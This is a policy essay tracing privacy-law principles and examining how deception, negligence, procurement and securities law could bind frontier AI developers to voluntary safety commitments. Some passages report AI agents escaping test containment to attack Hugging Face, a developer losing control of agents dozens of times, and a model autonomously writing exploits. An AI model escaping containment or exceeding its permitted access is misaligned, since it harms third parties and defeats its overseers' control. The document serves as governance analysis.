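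The Central Intelligence Agency and agencies whose main work is enforcing criminal law have more freedom and may exempt whole systems of records from most of the act. They can deny people access to their files and waive the duty to keep only relevant and necessary data. But they must still keep each system secure and publish a notice that it exists. The 1973 committee gave legislators little help with these exemptions because it had not examined intelligence records. APDU's *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) adds that the act generally does not cover parts of the president's office whose only job is to advise and assist the president.

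Some exemption is hard to avoid, because a suspect who could read an investigator's file could defeat the investigation. Still, these exemptions weakened the act in the field where the abuses of the early 1970s had occurred. In response to those abuses, the act does bar even exempt agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights of speech, religion and assembly, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the records belong to an authorised law enforcement activity. The last exception leaves police considerable room to keep such records.

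European legislators separated these fields too. The EU regulation does not apply to national security or to police work on crime, but a directive adopted alongside it in 2016 sets privacy rules for police and prosecutors.

### What legislators added

Neither the 1973 code nor the OECD Guidelines required a regulator. The EU's 1995 Directive required every member state to have an independent one. Cate notes that these authorities needed the power to audit systems, investigate complaints and enforce sanctions, and that individuals also had to be able to pursue their rights themselves. The 2016 regulation added heavy fines across the Union. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States without sufficient protection.

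Schwartz and Solove found no duty to report data breaches in the 1973 code, the OECD Guidelines or the 1995 Directive. California introduced one by statute in 2002, without an earlier code to build on, and every other American state had passed its own version by 2018. The EU followed the United States. Under its regulation, a company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours and must inform the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

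The EU regulation also requires organisations to design privacy protection into their systems, and gives people a right to take their data to a competing service. People can object to important decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, a protection that goes back to a French statute of 1978. The OECD Guidelines already let people have data erased after a successful challenge, and the regulation extended this right to other cases, such as data that a company no longer needs.

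The EU regulation also reversed the default for collecting data. The OECD text says there "should be limits" but leaves them mostly open, whereas the regulation forbids any processing unless the organisation can point to one of six legal grounds. Consent is one of these grounds, but it does not cancel the organisation's other duties. Even after a customer clicks "accept", a company may not collect more data than its purpose requires.

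But the European limits also have weak points. Another of the six grounds allows processing for a company's "legitimate interests" unless the individual's interests outweigh them, and the company makes the initial judgment. Brazil adopted a similar ground, though IAPP notes that the Brazilian law confines it to specific purposes and strictly necessary data. Hong Kong's ordinance forbids new uses without consent but makes exceptions for emergencies, research, some legal proceedings and news in the public interest.

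In *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law*, Schwartz and Peifer trace the difference between Europe and the United States to how each legal system sees the individual. European law treats the individual as the holder of a fundamental right, while American law treats the individual as a consumer in a market. A consumer mainly needs information and a choice, but someone must protect a right even when its holder has not read the privacy notice. This distinction explains general consumer policy better than it explains American laws on credit or health, which directly restrict some uses of personal data.

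### Did the principles fail?

Cate concluded that the principles had "failed in practice" because legislators and regulators had come to manage people's choices instead of protecting their privacy. Even European law, with its longer list of principles, relied heavily on consent. One large American financial institution told Cate that it had no difficulty with European consent rules. It printed the consent above the signature line on its account-opening form, so nobody could open an account without agreeing.

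Cate's alternative would base the law on harm. Governments would prohibit uses of data that are always harmful and leave harmless uses unregulated. They would require consent only for sensitive uses where consent was likely to work, and make organisations compensate people for tangible harm they caused negligently or intentionally. The model is consumer law, under which a business can't defend a fraud by showing that the customer was notified of it or consented to it.

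This account of decay fits the path from the OECD's eight principles to the FTC's four better than it fits the 1973 code. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems wanted "procedures" that let people take part in decisions about their records, and said that its approach gave no basis for deciding in advance which data organisations should hold. The proposed remedy is also open to question, because Cate defines tangible harm as damage to persons or property. People whose medical history became public might recover nothing if they lost neither money nor a job.

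Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, defended the principles more warmly in *The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices* (2017) but agreed that they were not enough. His IAI News essay *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control*, adapted from that article, cites an estimate that an ordinary internet user would need 76 working days to read a year's privacy policies, even quickly. Companies that offer people more control also shift risk onto them, although individuals are badly placed to judge it. Hartzog would reserve individual control for when it works best and otherwise hold companies accountable (IAI News). The essay exaggerates when it calls consent the centrepiece of the entire EU regulation, which has five other lawful grounds for processing personal data.

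Hartzog's remedies in *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2019) include mandatory deletion, limits on collection and purpose, and duties of care and loyalty that customers cannot waive. Hartzog and Richards took the criticism further in *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2021), arguing that the principles assume processing data is worthwhile, even though an organisation can follow every rule and still use data to oppress people. They wanted outright bans on some practices, and feared that Congress would enact a weak copy of European law and consider the matter settled.

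Cate and Hartzog agree that notice and choice failed, and disagree mainly about limits on collecting data. Cate thinks that merely holding accurate data seldom hurts anyone, and points to credit reports, which would be useless if borrowers could remove unpaid debts. That example is a stronger argument against requiring consent than against limiting collection, because the law can limit collection without giving each borrower a veto. Data breaches support Hartzog's case for limits, because thieves cannot steal data that a company never collected or has already deleted.

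Defenders of the principles can answer that the evidence about unread notices counts against only the shortened American version. Even if consumers don't read notices, journalists and regulators can use them to compare a company's statements with its conduct, and the FTC needs such statements to prove deception. IAPP accepts that the critics have a point, but values the principles as a common language that governments still use to draft their laws.

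### Which duties survived

Nearly every law kept the duties to disclose, to follow a procedure and to keep data secure. Laws kept limits on what data organisations may collect and how they may use it much less consistently. The Privacy Act's exemptions follow much the same pattern. An exempt police database still needs a public notice and security measures but may hold irrelevant data. A likely reason is that limits on use cost companies more. A company can publish a notice without changing its business, and it already has reasons to protect its data from theft, but a limit on use gets in the way whenever it finds a profitable new purpose for old data.

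The laws often kept a limit but let the organisation it was meant to restrain define it. In the United States, a federal agency declares its own routine uses, and a website could decide what its notice permitted. In Canada, a company identifies the purposes that limit what it can collect, although the act requires those purposes to be reasonable.

Limits held better where someone other than the company set their scope or could enforce them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lists the purposes for which a company may obtain a credit report. Illinois has forbidden companies to sell biometric data since 2008 and lets individuals sue. European countries gave enforcement to independent regulators. The American laws also cover particular kinds of data with familiar dangers, which made strict rules easier to pass, so it is unclear from the privacy record how much outside control achieved by itself.

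Legislators can also restore a lost limit. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, restricts collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer has requested. The FTC had left this kind of limit off its list 25 years earlier. The law also bans the sale of sensitive data, even with consent.

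## How a promise can bind a company without a new statute

The FTC began holding companies to their own privacy policies in 1998, and it never got the general privacy law it asked for in 2000. Existing law can give a safety promise some force in the same way, even if legislators are still debating a new statute or have given up on one. Four bodies of law matter most for frontier developers.

| Route | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
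|---|---|---|
| Deception law | A misleading statement that matters to consumers | The FTC and state attorneys general; in many states, consumers too |
| Negligence | Injury or damage caused by a lack of reasonable care | The injured party, through a lawsuit |
| Government purchasing and budgets | A condition attached to public money | The agency that controls the money |
| Securities law | A misleading statement that matters to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors |

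### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC first applied this reasoning to online privacy in 1998, against GeoCities, a company that hosted personal websites. GeoCities had told members it would not pass on details such as their income and marital status without permission. The FTC alleged that outside marketers had received those details anyway. GeoCities settled and accepted an order requiring it to post a clear privacy notice.

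The orders that result from FTC deception cases are often more important than the cases themselves. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The order had turned Facebook's promises into specific legal duties, though only for Facebook.

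States have similar laws, and their attorneys general are now using them against OpenAI. Eight states sued the company in their own courts on 14 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana accuse OpenAI of making misleading statements about the chatbot's safety (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Florida had filed a similar suit on 1 June (EPIC, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It combines consumer-protection claims with product liability and tort claims (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), so Florida could lose on deception and still win on another ground. OpenAI says that ChatGPT already has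 protections for children and that it wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

Those suits are about a consumer product. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the California Attorney General filed on 16 November, concerns promises much closer to those in a safety framework. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

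California is suing OpenAI under the state's general Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Such penalties can add up to a large sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer-protection laws. The trial judge had reached that total by counting each misleading communication about the company's pelvic mesh implants as a separate violation. OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report on the incident, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

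California's deception claim may depend on how the promises were worded. A court can compare "we test every model in an isolated network" with what happened, but "robust monitoring" is harder to prove false, and courts routinely dismiss vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, which may be one reason California included it.

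Deception law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. A developer that has published nothing has no promise to break. If a developer has promised to pause development at a certain level of risk, a careful lawyer would advise it to say instead that it will "consider appropriate measures". Unfairness law limits this incentive a little, since it can apply to harmful conduct by a company that made no promises. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot stay silent, though they can still be vague.

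A settlement can go further than the original promise. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The measures bound only Meta, but Levy reports that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, as the stage theory would predict. California had earlier obtained commitments from OpenAI without a lawsuit because the company needed the Attorney General's clearance to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

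### Industry custom in negligence cases

Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. It does not enforce promises directly, but voluntary commitments can serve as evidence when a court decides what reasonable care would have involved.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty already applies to frontier developers. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs or best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Wildeford applies this to voluntary commitments, arguing that once a safety practice is common among developers and experts endorse it, a court may hold other developers to it. Negligence law can therefore apply to a company that never made the promise, whereas deception law cannot.

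A New York case shows how this works. In 1976, a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered and badly cut a tenant named Vincent Trimarco. No statute required the landlord to replace the door, but landlords had commonly been installing safety glass for years. In 1982, the state's highest court held that a jury could treat the landlord's failure to follow this custom as evidence of negligence if it also found the custom reasonable.

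There is little case law on general-purpose AI. In one hypothetical case from May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues describe researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The attack on Hugging Face two years later was broadly similar. A victim who sued OpenAI could compare its containment with other developers' practices and with what OpenAI itself had published. But if every major lab has the same problem, as OpenAI suggests, the comparison with other labs might help the defence.

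The main objection to relying on custom is that a careless industry sets a low standard. An American court addressed this in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have warned the crews, but most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Following custom is therefore not a complete defence. Still, showing that one company fell below its competitors' standard is easier than showing that all of them were careless, especially when most of the experts work for those companies.

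Commitments can also affect whether a court considers a harm foreseeable, and defendants are usually not liable for harm they could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many frontier companies openly acknowledge that people could misuse their models, which makes it harder for those companies to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. A safety framework that lists a risk could help a plaintiff in the same way. But this also gives developers a reason not to look for risks or write them down, even though society relies heavily on developers to discover them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that tort liability is in some respects "actively perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate the risks instead.

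Negligence law has other weaknesses that matter more for AI than for shower doors. A victim must prove that the developer's conduct led to the model's behaviour and that this behaviour caused the injury, and someone whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A catastrophe could cause more harm than the company is worth, so the threat of damages would not fully deter the company. Cases take years, and most settle before a judge can set a precedent. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a secondary role and would choose regulation if they could have only one.

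Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. But the stronger role Weil proposes for liability would require changes in the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists the need to prove negligence among the main shortcomings of current law. The alternative is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took all due care. That would give developers a stronger incentive to be safe, but it would make it much less important whether they had followed industry custom.

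### A framework spreads through audits and budgets

Governments can also make a voluntary standard a condition of receiving public money. A 2013 executive order called for voluntary cybersecurity guidance for critical infrastructure, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Cybersecurity Framework in response the next year. A 2014 statute confirmed NIST's role but kept the standards explicitly voluntary.

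Federal agencies already had officials responsible for computer security and inspectors general who audited it every year. In 2016, as Liu recounts, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five functions. Agencies were therefore measuring themselves against the framework a year before a new executive order made it mandatory in 2017. The order gave them 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and an agency that did badly risked cuts to its technology budget.

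Liu believes government contracts then led private companies to adopt the framework. This is likely, though Liu gives no figures, and some companies may have adopted it simply because it was useful. The mandate is also fragile, because a president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

Several states later rewarded companies for following the framework. Ohio's 2018 law lets a company defend itself against some data-breach lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law expressly does not create a minimum standard, so a company may choose not to follow a framework, but it then cannot use this defence. Utah and Iowa passed similar laws. Liu groups Connecticut with these states, but its 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages.

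These safe-harbour statutes encourage companies to follow a voluntary standard without requiring them to. But they weaken the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, because they make it harder for a judge to find that a whole industry should have done more. If the framework falls behind attackers' methods, a company that followed it may still escape liability. Texas adapted the idea to AI in a 2025 act, which protects some companies that discover their own violations through internal review while following NIST's guidance on AI risk.

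### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Liu expects federal purchasing to work for AI as it did for cybersecurity, since developers want government contracts and the prestige that comes with them. But the government can also use its influence as a customer against a company's safety commitments.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax these terms and, when the company refused, excluded Claude from its supply chain. The Pentagon relied on a 2018 statute on supply-chain security, which lets an agency bar a supplier when this is necessary to protect national security and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The exclusion goes further than a customer's ordinary decision to buy something else, because it also covers contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

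The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a central question for the D.C. Circuit was whether this definition covers a supplier that openly limits what its product may do. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing government tasks. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted over the company's refusal of an essential contract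 term, not its support for AI regulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also points to a conflicting decision by a federal court in California on a parallel designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes the related criticism that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites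 three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because no military wants a tool that might refuse an order during an operation. But if the ruling stands, a developer that wants defence work has a strong reason to leave such limits out of its contracts and models. Other commitments will probably suffer less, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities or publishing a safety framework does not stop a customer from using the model.

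### Safety statements to investors

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, which will subject what it says about safety to stricter securities rules. Fraud is already illegal in private share sales. In a public offering, buyers can also sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead anyone if the registration statement, the main document for investors, contains a false statement that matters to them. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

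Investors have used securities law to challenge safety claims. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. But in 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna over statements about integrity and compliance, which the court considered too generic for investors to rely on. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk than general ones, as they do in consumer law.

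A company can also protect itself by disclosing more. If a prospectus warns that the developer may change its safety policies or fail to follow them, investors have little basis for complaint if it does either. But the warning has to be honest. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing privacy failures as a possible risk when, they alleged, it already knew of a serious one.

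Lawsuits may be especially important at Anthropic because, according to Fortune's report on the filing, its share structure gives public shareholders almost no control. They could not vote out directors who abandoned a safety commitment, but they could sue if the company had misled them about it. Such a suit would compensate them only for losses on their shares. It would not compensate members of the public harmed by the model, and investors would have no claim if a broken promise left the share price unchanged or raised it.

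## What frontier AI developers have promised and how far they comply

Whether a court can hold a developer to a safety promise depends on how the developer worded it. Since 2023, developers have made their main promises in three texts arranged by governments and in their own safety frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls voluntary commitments the "actually operative" mechanism for governing the most capable AI systems.

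### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what they promised:

1. Have insiders and outsiders red-team new models, which means trying to make them cause harm, with attention to biological and cyber risks, self-replication and bias.
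2. Work towards sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools that show when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests.
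7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments includes a promise to withhold a model that does badly in testing. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one.

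The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". But the commitments set no date for those regulations. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and left the commitments as they were.

### The Seoul commitments

Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

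The Seoul text of May 2024, which AGORA reproduces, repeats the White House list almost item for item as "current best practices". It then adds a procedure in which a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, gives examples of such situations, and explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds. If the safeguards cannot do so, the company will not develop or deploy the model.

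A note to the text says that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text leaves that assessment to the company. Home governments and other "trusted actors" may advise on the thresholds, but the company sets them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both say they had kept the pledge.

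### The G7 code and its reporting scheme

The G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. It provides "voluntary guidance" for use while governments develop more lasting rules. Most of its eleven actions tell organisations what they "should" do or are "encouraged" to do. Much of the content matches the White House list. The additions include reporting incidents, publishing risk management policies, and protecting personal data and intellectual property in training data.

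Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to answer every question once a year, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. OECD staff check that the company is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove a company from its list for acting inconsistently with its report, but someone else would probably have to discover the inconsistency.

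The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version in May 2026, aimed partly at small and medium-sized firms, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. Among the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive reports by mid-2026, but Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

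### What a safety framework contains

Twelve companies have published the safety framework that the Seoul text calls for. Anthropic's is named the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how a complete framework would work. The developer states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable warning sign, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. It decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model reaches that score and how well they must work. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses development or deployment until they are ready.

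Most real frameworks leave more to judgment, though some describe in detail who makes the decision. At OpenAI, staff report a model's capabilities and planned safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

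### Mythos and the federal review

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model Mythos because it could attack computer systems. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. No statute required Anthropic to limit access, so this is the clearest case so far of a developer doing roughly what the Seoul companies promised. But Anthropic restricted only the model's release, and it released a successor with more safeguards two months later.

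The federal government responded with a voluntary scheme. President Trump withdrew a first draft in May, partly because its review period was too long, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision, work with the government to choose trusted partners who will get a covered model early, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it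 to those partners.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. This clause does not restrict Congress or the powers that agencies hold under other laws.

The Commerce Department used such a power that same month. Within days of Anthropic's public release of Fable 5, the successor to Mythos, the department ordered the company to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute adds that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Unlike the review, which is optional and takes place before release, the directive was compulsory and came after it. It gave the companies' voluntary promises no legal force, because it relied on the government's control of exports and not on anything in a safety framework.

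Developers may also find the review hard to refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said the government might use it to impose "soft mandates", and TechTarget doubted that it would remain voluntary in practice for companies seeking federal contracts. The Fable 5 suspension gives developers another reason to cooperate early.

Some developers have also agreed to let the US government test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The Trump administration later restructured the US AI Safety Institute to focus on security, as Liu notes, and its successor at NIST is the Center for AI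 Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

The calls for Congress to make the review compulsory do not show that developers want this. One, reported in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), came from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

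### How hard the promises are

The table scores each promise on its own terms, leaving aside any statute that now refers to it.

| Promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Low: voluntary | Low: few testable criteria | Low: nobody monitors them | [–,–,–] |
| G7 code (2023) and reports (2025) | Low: guidance | Low: conduct left open, though reports have a fixed form | Low: the OECD can delist but does not check substance | [–,–,–] |
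| Seoul commitments (2024) | Low: voluntary | Moderate: a deadline and required contents | Low: the company judges itself | [–,p,–] |
| Company safety frameworks | Low: the company can revise them | Moderate at best: steps described, thresholds often vague | Low: executives usually decide | [–,p,–] |
| Federal review (2026) | Low: developers opt in | Moderate: a time limit and a classified threshold | Moderate: the NSA's director designates models | [–,p,d] |

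Only the federal review lets an outside body decide anything. The NSA's director can rule that a model is covered, but cannot demand access to it or stop its release. The threshold may be exact, but it is classified, so the public cannot check how the government applies it.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) was the first comprehensive study of compliance. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

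The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, but the eight companies that joined in September 2023 had had over fifteen months and averaged only 45%, compared with 69% for the original seven.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none showed all three of the practices the researchers looked for. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its body. The lower figure must be correct, because five companies with at most two of the three points each could not have brought the average above 21%. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for this low score, since a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has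 good reason to advertise the reward.

Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and so met the commitment without doing anything. The other half averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

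Some promises were too vague to score with confidence. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so the scores on the vaguer commitments are probably generous. They recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

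### Ratings of Seoul and the safety frameworks

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul text to check. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish one. Of the 20 companies that had signed by November 2025, eight still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). All three Chinese signatories were among them.

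The Future of Life Institute looked at nine leading developers in July 2026. Seven had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published frameworks. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai (the Chinese company that signed as Zhipu), had still not published one well over a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. The institute asked seven experts to grade each company's framework from A to F, using evidence up to 3 June.

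Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The table shows the institute's grades beside SaferAI's scores for risk governance, the part of a framework that covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

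| Seoul signatory | Framework published by mid-2026 | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Risk governance score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B– | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 12% |
| Meta | Yes | C– | 15% |
| xAI | Yes | D | 16% |
| Z.ai | No | D– | Not scored |
| Mistral | No | F | Not scored |

Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but they differ on the other three, partly because they measured different things on different dates. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Nine scored zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

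These low scores depend partly on what the evaluators chose to measure. SaferAI's benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by its own researchers, and it compares a young industry's paperwork with that of industries with decades of practice. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its index scores companies partly on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best provision any competitor had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore have included many of the provisions they left out, at least on paper.

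### What public evidence cannot show

These researchers could not observe what companies did internally. When Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero, it might have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. This uncertainty matters most for the security of model weights, because publishing detailed defences would help thieves. Researchers could also give credit to a company that published a careful framework and then ignored it. Anthropic and Meta describe their frameworks as substantially implemented, but they reported this themselves in a survey.

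A developer can be rated highly for its safety practices and still have a serious incident. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. That same month, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, and California now alleges that the company had broken its own internal policies. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute had noted that this left that period largely unassessed. The institute could identify this gap from published documents, but it could not tell from them whether OpenAI's containment worked.

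The studies also don't measure what companies were doing before they signed. Companies may already have been red-teaming their models and guarding their weights for commercial reasons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven companies scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect which companies signed early more than any effect of signing.

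### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, presenting it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. According to one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

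The previous version already contained a weaker form of this condition. Under that version, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to build an equally dangerous model. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk "would be small" in that case. Version 3.0 extended this exception from safeguards to the pause.

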